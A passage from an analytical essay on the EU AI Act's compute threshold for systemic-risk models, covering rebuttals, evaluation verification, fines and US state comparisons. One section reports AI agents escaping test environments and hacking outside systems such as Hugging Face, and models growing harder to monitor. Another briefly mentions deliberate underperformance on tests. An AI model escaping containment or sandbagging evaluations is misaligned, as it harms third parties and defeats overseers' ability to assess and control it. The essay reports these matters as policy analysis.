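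The Commission can recruit experts through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. This flexibility is probably necessary because organisations usually gain experience with unreleased frontier models by working with the companies that build them.

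The regulation covers evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine, but not how the Commission decides rebuttals or designations. The Commission therefore still has no published rules on when it would test a model before answering a rebuttal.

### What a check on a rebuttal would need

Compute records are the hardest to verify from outside. For the dense model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the provider estimates 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If it had actually trained the model on 20 trillion tokens, the run would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. With access to the parameters, the Commission could confirm their number but not the number of tokens. On 10,000 H100 chips at 50% utilisation, the longer run takes 28 days instead of 21, so the Commission might detect the difference from the bill for the chips. But the reported run would also take 28 days at 37.5% utilisation,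 so the Commission would also need the training logs, which come from the provider. Articles 91 and 92 do not allow the Commission to demand records from the company that rented out the chips, unless that company is also the provider.

A provider that submits a rebuttal has normally conceded that its model exceeds the threshold, so the exact compute total matters less than the provider's forecast of the model's performance. To check that forecast, the Commission would need the provider's plans for post-training, as well as the scores and compute of the smaller models from which the provider extrapolated. It could then recalculate the forecast and see whether the provider had left out models that performed unusually well.

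For a finished model, the Commission would want to repeat the provider's tests and then try to get higher scores. It would need the provider's test settings and access to the model, ideally without safeguards. It should also ask what the provider tried before choosing those settings. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access alone does not reveal such decisions, because providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy to make the choices visible without prescribing them. Even without a taxonomy, the Commission has good reason to ask about these choices, because weak testing helps a rebuttal.

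Competing providers hold the evaluation results for the most advanced models. The Commission can request those providers' Article 55 documentation, including their evaluations. But Article 91 concerns the compliance of the provider that receives the request, and it does not settle whether the Commission may use the answers in a competitor's case. The documents would also not be comparable if the companies ran different tests, or the same tests with different harnesses. The Commission would get a better comparison by testing the provider's model and several leading models itself, but this would cost several times as much.

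The European Commission would then have to let the provider respond to results that competitors may regard as trade secrets. In cases that may lead to a fine, the Commission generally gives named outside lawyers and technical experts access to the unredacted file under the implementing regulation, on condition that they do not pass it on to the company they represent. The same arrangement would suit rebuttals well, because a provider's experts could check the comparison without the provider seeing its competitors' data, but the Commission has not extended it to rebuttals.

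### Staff and the first requests

Evaluations on this scale would strain the AI Office. Stan reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the unit in charge had 36 people in July 2026. Uuk reports that The New York Times counted about 40 in the AI safety unit in September. Either count gives about three people for each of the 12 developers that had a model above the threshold by mid-2025, and the staff also have to supervise the testing, security and incident duties. Outside experts can do some of the testing, but the office's staff must still choose them, define their task and judge their results.

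The Commission sent its first round of formal requests to more than 30 AI companies, starting in late August. It confirmed that number but did not name the companies, according to the Swiss financial news site cash.ch, which reports that the requests concerned possible copyright infringements as well as security risks. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that the Commission had asked the main companies about their safety measures, their use of outside testers and their monitoring of models after release. All had replied, and the AI Office was still analysing the answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

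On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

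None of the reported questions in either round concerned whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, but the requests show how much the AI Office depends on what companies tell it. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as required but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In her view, the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The victim of a hacking incident may report it, but nobody outside the provider would necessarily notice that a training run had exceeded 10^25 FLOP or that a test had used too low a token limit.

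### The open letter and the Commission's position

In November 2026, three civil-society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the EU's heads of government in the European Council. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, such as those about compute use and evaluation results. They also ask the Commission to follow up its information requests with its other powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

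The letter is right that classification starts with the provider, which estimates the compute and decides whether the total requires a notification. This hardly matters for the largest models, such as Grok-3, which is so far above the threshold that even a large error in its compute figure would not change its status. Self-declaration is a bigger weakness for models near the threshold and for rebuttals, where a modest change in the figures can decide the case. The Commission can reject a rebuttal it cannot verify because the provider bears the burden of proof, but this protects the Commission only if it notices that something is missing.

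Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, according to Martino Lena.

The Commission does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. Its general position, set out on the page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* before the powers took effect, is that technical dialogues with providers remain "a first tool of choice", ahead of formal powers. The page also states that the AI Office has been receiving information from providers since 2025 and has set up the structures and skills it needs for enforcement. In Lisbon, Virkkunen similarly described information requests as the normal first step and investigations as a possible next one.

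A dialogue is a reasonable way to treat companies that want to comply. It saves scarce staff time and can clear up a misunderstanding about which compute counts. It is less suited to the problem in the letter, because a provider that has chosen its figures carefully can also defend them in a dialogue. The AI Office would have to check at least some declarations independently, including ones that look plausible, to learn how reliable they are.

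### Fines for false or missing information

Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider for ignoring an information request, for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", or for refusing access to a model. The Commission does not have to prove that the model was dangerous or wrongly classified, but it must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The usual maximum fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million applies.

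The provision on false information may not cover everything in a rebuttal. That provision appears in the same point as failure to answer a request under Article 91, whereas a provider submits its rebuttal under Article 52 without being asked. The Commission can remove the doubt by repeating its most important questions, for example on the token limit or the number of test runs, in a formal request, since a false answer would then clearly be punishable.

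An honest forecast that turns out to be wrong is not false information, and neither is a truthful report of a weak test if the provider disclosed the settings. Fines therefore discourage invented figures and concealed results more than they discourage half-hearted testing, which the Commission can detect only by running better tests itself.

The deterrent also depends on the size of the company. Suppose a provider could save €10 million in compliance costs by concealing its best test results. With a turnover of €20 billion, it would risk a fine of up to €600 million, so concealment would lose money on average if the chance of discovery were above 1.7%. With a turnover of €200 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, and concealment would lose money on average only if the chance were above 67%. These figures assume the maximum fine, although Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate,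 and they ignore reputational damage. The smaller company is also more likely to file a rebuttal, because its best model may be only just above the threshold.

False information is more likely to be discovered as time passes. The implementing regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, starting from the infringement or, if the infringement continues, from the day it ends. Each information request or other investigative step restarts the period, up to a normal limit of ten years. Once a model is on sale, independent testers can publish benchmark scores that expose an implausible forecast. These scores are much less likely to expose a false compute figure near the threshold, because compute estimates based on them are too rough.

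## Whether the compute rule depends on evaluation

The AI Act classifies models by capability and treats training compute as evidence of it. If nobody contests a classification, the Commission can apply the rule without testing any models, because providers add up their own compute and notify the Commission. The rule depends on evaluation in contested cases, when a provider argues that a model above 10^25 FLOP is less capable than the most advanced models, or when the Commission wants to designate a model below that threshold for its capability. The main exceptions are designations based mostly on a model's reach and rebuttals in which the provider concedes the model's capability but disputes its risk, though such a rebuttal would still need tests of particular dangerous skills.

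### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this division of labour in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They argue that compute correlates with training loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Suppose each correlation were 0.8 and the quantities had no other connection. The correlation between compute and capability would be 0.8², or 0.64, and the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or 0.51. Compute would account for about 41% of the variation in capability and 26% of the variation in risk.

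Heim and Koessler conclude that cruder measures should carry lighter and more provisional duties. Compute can trigger notification, evaluation and risk assessment, as well as precautions that the company may drop if tests show they are unnecessary. But it should not determine which safeguards a company must ultimately have. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it begins a full ecological risk assessment.

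Heim and Koessler think the rebuttal procedure in Article 52(2) fits this scheme well. The Act's duties to mitigate risks and secure the model fit less well, because they apply to every model in the class. Heim and Koessler wanted the Code of Practice to grade those duties by test results.

Later results have weakened one of their assumptions. In 2024 they expected that improvements after pre-training would not let a model skip several generations of scaling, and they cited estimates that such improvements were equivalent to using 5 to 20 times the training compute. DeepSeek gained 13 index points between V3 and V3.2, roughly the gain expected from 25 times the compute at the average rate for the Llama models. Some of that gain came from further pre-training, but it is still large enough to make compute less reliable as a first filter.

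The filter also saves less work as more models exceed its threshold. Kumar and Manning accept the argument for a filter, but their median projection is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10^26. If providers contested a fifth of the 165 classifications, the Commission would have to compare 33 models with the frontier.

### Compute as an unreliable proxy

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that compute is good enough even for a first filter. Small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Researchers also struggle to predict which abilities appear at which scale, so it is hard to tell whether a threshold is in the right place. No government has given a scientific justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26.

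Her examples compare parameter counts rather than compute, and the models were not among the most advanced. The examples are good evidence that parameter count is a poor guide to the capabilities of ordinary models, but weaker evidence about which models are the most capable. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was a strong reply until 2025, when GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5, probably with less training compute.

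Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but misdescribes the laws and the role that thresholds play in them. Their criticism is partly fair for the EU. Hooker treats 10^25 as a rigid boundary between levels of risk, but the Act lets providers contest the presumption and lets the Commission change the threshold or designate models below it. However, these powers help only if the Commission can measure capability.

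The more recent *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) supports Hooker, arguing that compute used after training threatens the whole approach of training-compute thresholds, although a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute. But if the threshold included this compute, a model's status would depend on how each customer used it. The paper considers adding a second, lower threshold as a possible fix.

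*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also takes up Hooker's argument, whereas *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts that thresholds are imprecise but defends them as a simple way to select models for closer attention.

Hooker's alternative would require more evaluation than the present rule. She proposes ranking models each year on an index that combines compute with other measures, including benchmarks for the risks that concern the government, and auditing the top 5% to 10%. Annex XIII is a loose version of such an index, without weights or automatic adjustment. If developers released 200 models in a year, Hooker's proposal would mean 10 to 20 audits, but the regulator would need comparable scores for all 200 to rank them, while the Act needs scores only for contested models. Hooker also warns that governments lack technical staff. This shortage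 would hinder her index at least as much as it hinders the Act.

### Whether evaluations can carry legal weight

Heim and Koessler would not use capability tests as the first filter, partly because the tests are easy to manipulate and hard for outsiders to check. They also note that it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. A rebuttal combines these difficulties, because the provider, who benefits from a low score, has to prove that the model lacks certain capabilities, possibly before the model exists.

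According to Recital 111, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer only after release, when other companies work with it. But the provider must submit any rebuttal with its notification, often long before then.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost thresholds may be the only tenable proxy until government agencies can evaluate AI systems' risks well. It distinguishes requiring a company to register a model, which at worst creates some unnecessary paperwork, from restricting how companies may deploy certain models, which needs a careful cost-benefit analysis. The AI Act's duty to notify is clearly close to registration, but Article 55 is harder to place because a security programme for a model's parameters costs much more than paperwork.

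The fixed test procedures that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would make evaluations more suitable for legal use, but their own failed test of DeepSeek-R1 suggests that errors would remain. A provider that contests capability only has to prove that its model is behind the most advanced models, not that it lacks every dangerous skill, so these errors matter less when the gap is large. On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-4 was 41 points behind GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If poor elicitation had lowered GPT-4's score by 15 points, it would still be 26 points behind. With the same error, a model that appeared to be 10 points behind would actually be 5 points ahead. Evaluations are probably good enough to release models from several years ago from the presumption, but not models that trail by less than a year.

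### When the evidence is inconclusive

The compute rule still works when evaluations are poor, and the compute figure becomes more decisive, because the party with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is unclear. The European Commission places that burden on the provider if a model is above the threshold, so the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. If a model is below the threshold, the Commission has to justify designating it, so unclear evidence leaves it unclassified.

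Suppose two models have the same benchmark scores, and nobody can tell whether those scores put them among the most advanced. Their providers report 9.0 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Only the second model is in the systemic-risk class, although the two figures differ by less than the 30% error the Commission tolerates in a compute estimate.

The effect on accuracy is easy to calculate. Say that testing gives a clear and correct answer in a share *r* of contested cases, and that compute alone classifies 60% of the remaining models correctly. The overall accuracy is:

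accuracy = r + 0.6 × (1 − r)

If testing settles 90% of cases, the rule classifies 96% of models correctly. If testing settles 30%, compute determines the other 70%, and accuracy falls to 72%, even though every model still gets a classification.

The burden of proof gives the threshold some use even without reliable evaluations, and it gives the Commission a workable default while it builds its testing capacity. But it can replace evaluation only to a limited extent.

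The legislators chose a presumption that providers can contest, but it would become a fixed rule if evaluations were so poor that no provider could ever meet its burden of proof. The Commission also needs capability data to decide where to set the threshold, since Article 51(3) requires the threshold to reflect the state of the art.

Evaluation is also one of the main duties that classification imposes. If tests cannot establish whether a model is advanced, they will often fail to establish whether it is dangerous, so classifying the model will do less for safety. The duties to report incidents and secure the model would still help, because they do not depend on test scores.

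The burden of proof also determines who bears the consequences of mistakes. If a model above the threshold is wrongly presumed to pose systemic risk, its provider spends money on testing and security that the Act did not mean to require. The public bears the risk when a capable model falls below the threshold and its provider has none of the additional duties. The Act is therefore cautious about models above 10^25 FLOP and permissive about those below it, even when their capabilities are equally uncertain.

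### What a low score is worth

The value of a low score depends on elicitation. Suppose 100 models are above the threshold and half of them lack high-impact capabilities. A test gives a low score to 90% of those weaker models. It also gives a low score to 20% of the capable models if elicitation is careful, and to 50% if elicitation is poor and fails to bring out what they can do.

| | Careful elicitation | Poor elicitation |
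|---|---|---|
| Weaker models with a low score | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Capable models with a low score | 10 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Low scores that are right | 45 of 55 (82%) | 45 of 70 (64%) |
| High scores that are right | 40 of 45 (89%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

Before the test, each model had a 50% chance of belonging outside the class. A low score raises that to 82% with careful elicitation but only to 64% with poor elicitation, a gain of 14 percentage points instead of 32. Poor elicitation weakens high scores much less as evidence. Low scores would be right 95% of the time only if no more than two of the 50 capable models scored low.

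The result also depends on how many models above the threshold lack high-impact capabilities. If 80 of the 100 do, a low score is right 95% of the time with careful elicitation and 88% with poor elicitation. If only 20 do, the figures fall to 53% and 31%. An outdated threshold makes rebuttals more believable because it catches more models without those capabilities. If the Commission raised the threshold to catch mostly leading models, it would have reason to treat the remaining rebuttals with more suspicion.

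Providers of weak models are more likely to file a rebuttal, which makes a low score more credible. But providers whose careless testing produced a low score by accident are also more likely to file, which makes it less credible, and deliberate underperformance would reduce its credibility further.

Below the threshold, the same test has a different weakness, which is that most of its high scores could be wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 such models match the leaders. With careful elicitation, 40 of those 50 score high, but so do 95 of the weaker models, perhaps because their training data included the questions. Only about 30% of the high scorers then match the leaders. If the Commission gave all 135 high scorers a second test with the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 77% of those that scored high again would match the leaders. One high benchmark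 score is therefore a reason to investigate a model rather than to designate it.

### Fixed thresholds in California and New York

Two American states have simpler rules. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same threshold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under both laws, the heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenues of about $500 million or more. An earlier version of the New York law also required compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New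 York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue criterion | No | Yes, for the heavier duties | Yes, for the heavier duties |
| Rebuttal by the developer | Yes | No | None known |
| Power to add a model below the threshold | Yes | No | None known |
| Updating | By the Commission, when necessary | Yearly recommendations to the Legislature | General power to make rules, as needed |

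A Californian developer can work out from its training plan and its accounts whether the law applies to it, without anyone having to agree on a benchmark. This is one of the law's goals. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can determine their status before training, how complex this is, and whether outsiders can check it.

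California's compute rule misclassifies some models. It covers a mediocre model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which the developer cannot contest, but excludes a leading model trained with 3 × 10^25, which no agency can add. The legislature found that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary. In the EU, the Commission could bring such a model under the rules by a single decision.

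Mistakes also have lighter consequences for developers in these states. A smaller frontier developer mainly has to publish basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks. Davis Wright Tremaine puts New York's fines at $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, whereas the EU maximum rises with turnover. The states' combination of a crude threshold and fairly light duties is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend.

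In both states, large developers must still explain how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. But a poor evaluation there affects how the developer manages the model, not whether the law covers it.

### Whether a rebuttal is worth filing

The EU's procedure can correct errors only if providers use it, and many have little reason to. Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider will sell a model for two years, the systemic-risk duties cost €4 million a year, and a rebuttal costs €1 million to prepare. If the Commission decides after six months, a successful rebuttal saves 18 months of duties, or €6 million, so filing pays if the chance of success is above 17%. If the Commission takes 18 months, a successful rebuttal saves only €2 million, and the chance has to be above 50%.

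A company with another model in the class also saves less, because it still needs evaluators, secure infrastructure and a process for reporting incidents. If three quarters of the annual cost remained, a decision that took six months would save €1.5 million, and filing would pay only if the chance of success were above 67%. The largest developers therefore have little reason to contest the classification of an older model while their newest ones are clearly in the class.

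A rebuttal also requires developers to disclose much more than a notification does, including closely guarded technical details. The European Commission could obtain some of these details anyway by requesting the technical documentation, so the extra disclosure is mainly internal forecasts and unpublished test results.

Rebutting the presumption also has commercial drawbacks. A start-up that tells investors its model rivals the leaders would have to tell the Commission the opposite. Once the Commission publishes its official list, customers might notice that a model widely believed to exceed 10^25 FLOP is missing, even if the file stayed confidential. A rebuttal is also less useful to a company that plans to keep improving its model, because a substantial change can reopen the decision.

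The Code of Practice offers a less confrontational way to save money, because it treats models more lightly if they are similar to ones already assessed as safe. If this halved the annual cost in the first example to €2 million, a successful rebuttal would save only €3 million, and its chance of success would have to be above 33%, instead of 17%, to justify the attempt. Lighter treatment also depends on evaluation, since the provider needs evidence of similarity. But the provider can compare its model with one known model, possibly its own predecessor, under the same test conditions. It does not have to show that its model manifestly trails those of competitors, whose best results may be secret.

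However, the lighter treatment does not take the model out of the class, so it does not restore the exemptions for open-source models. A non-EU company that gives away its only model above the threshold probably has the most to gain from a successful rebuttal, which could remove up to seven duties. If it earns little from the model, it may also be the least able to pay for the tests that a convincing rebuttal requires.
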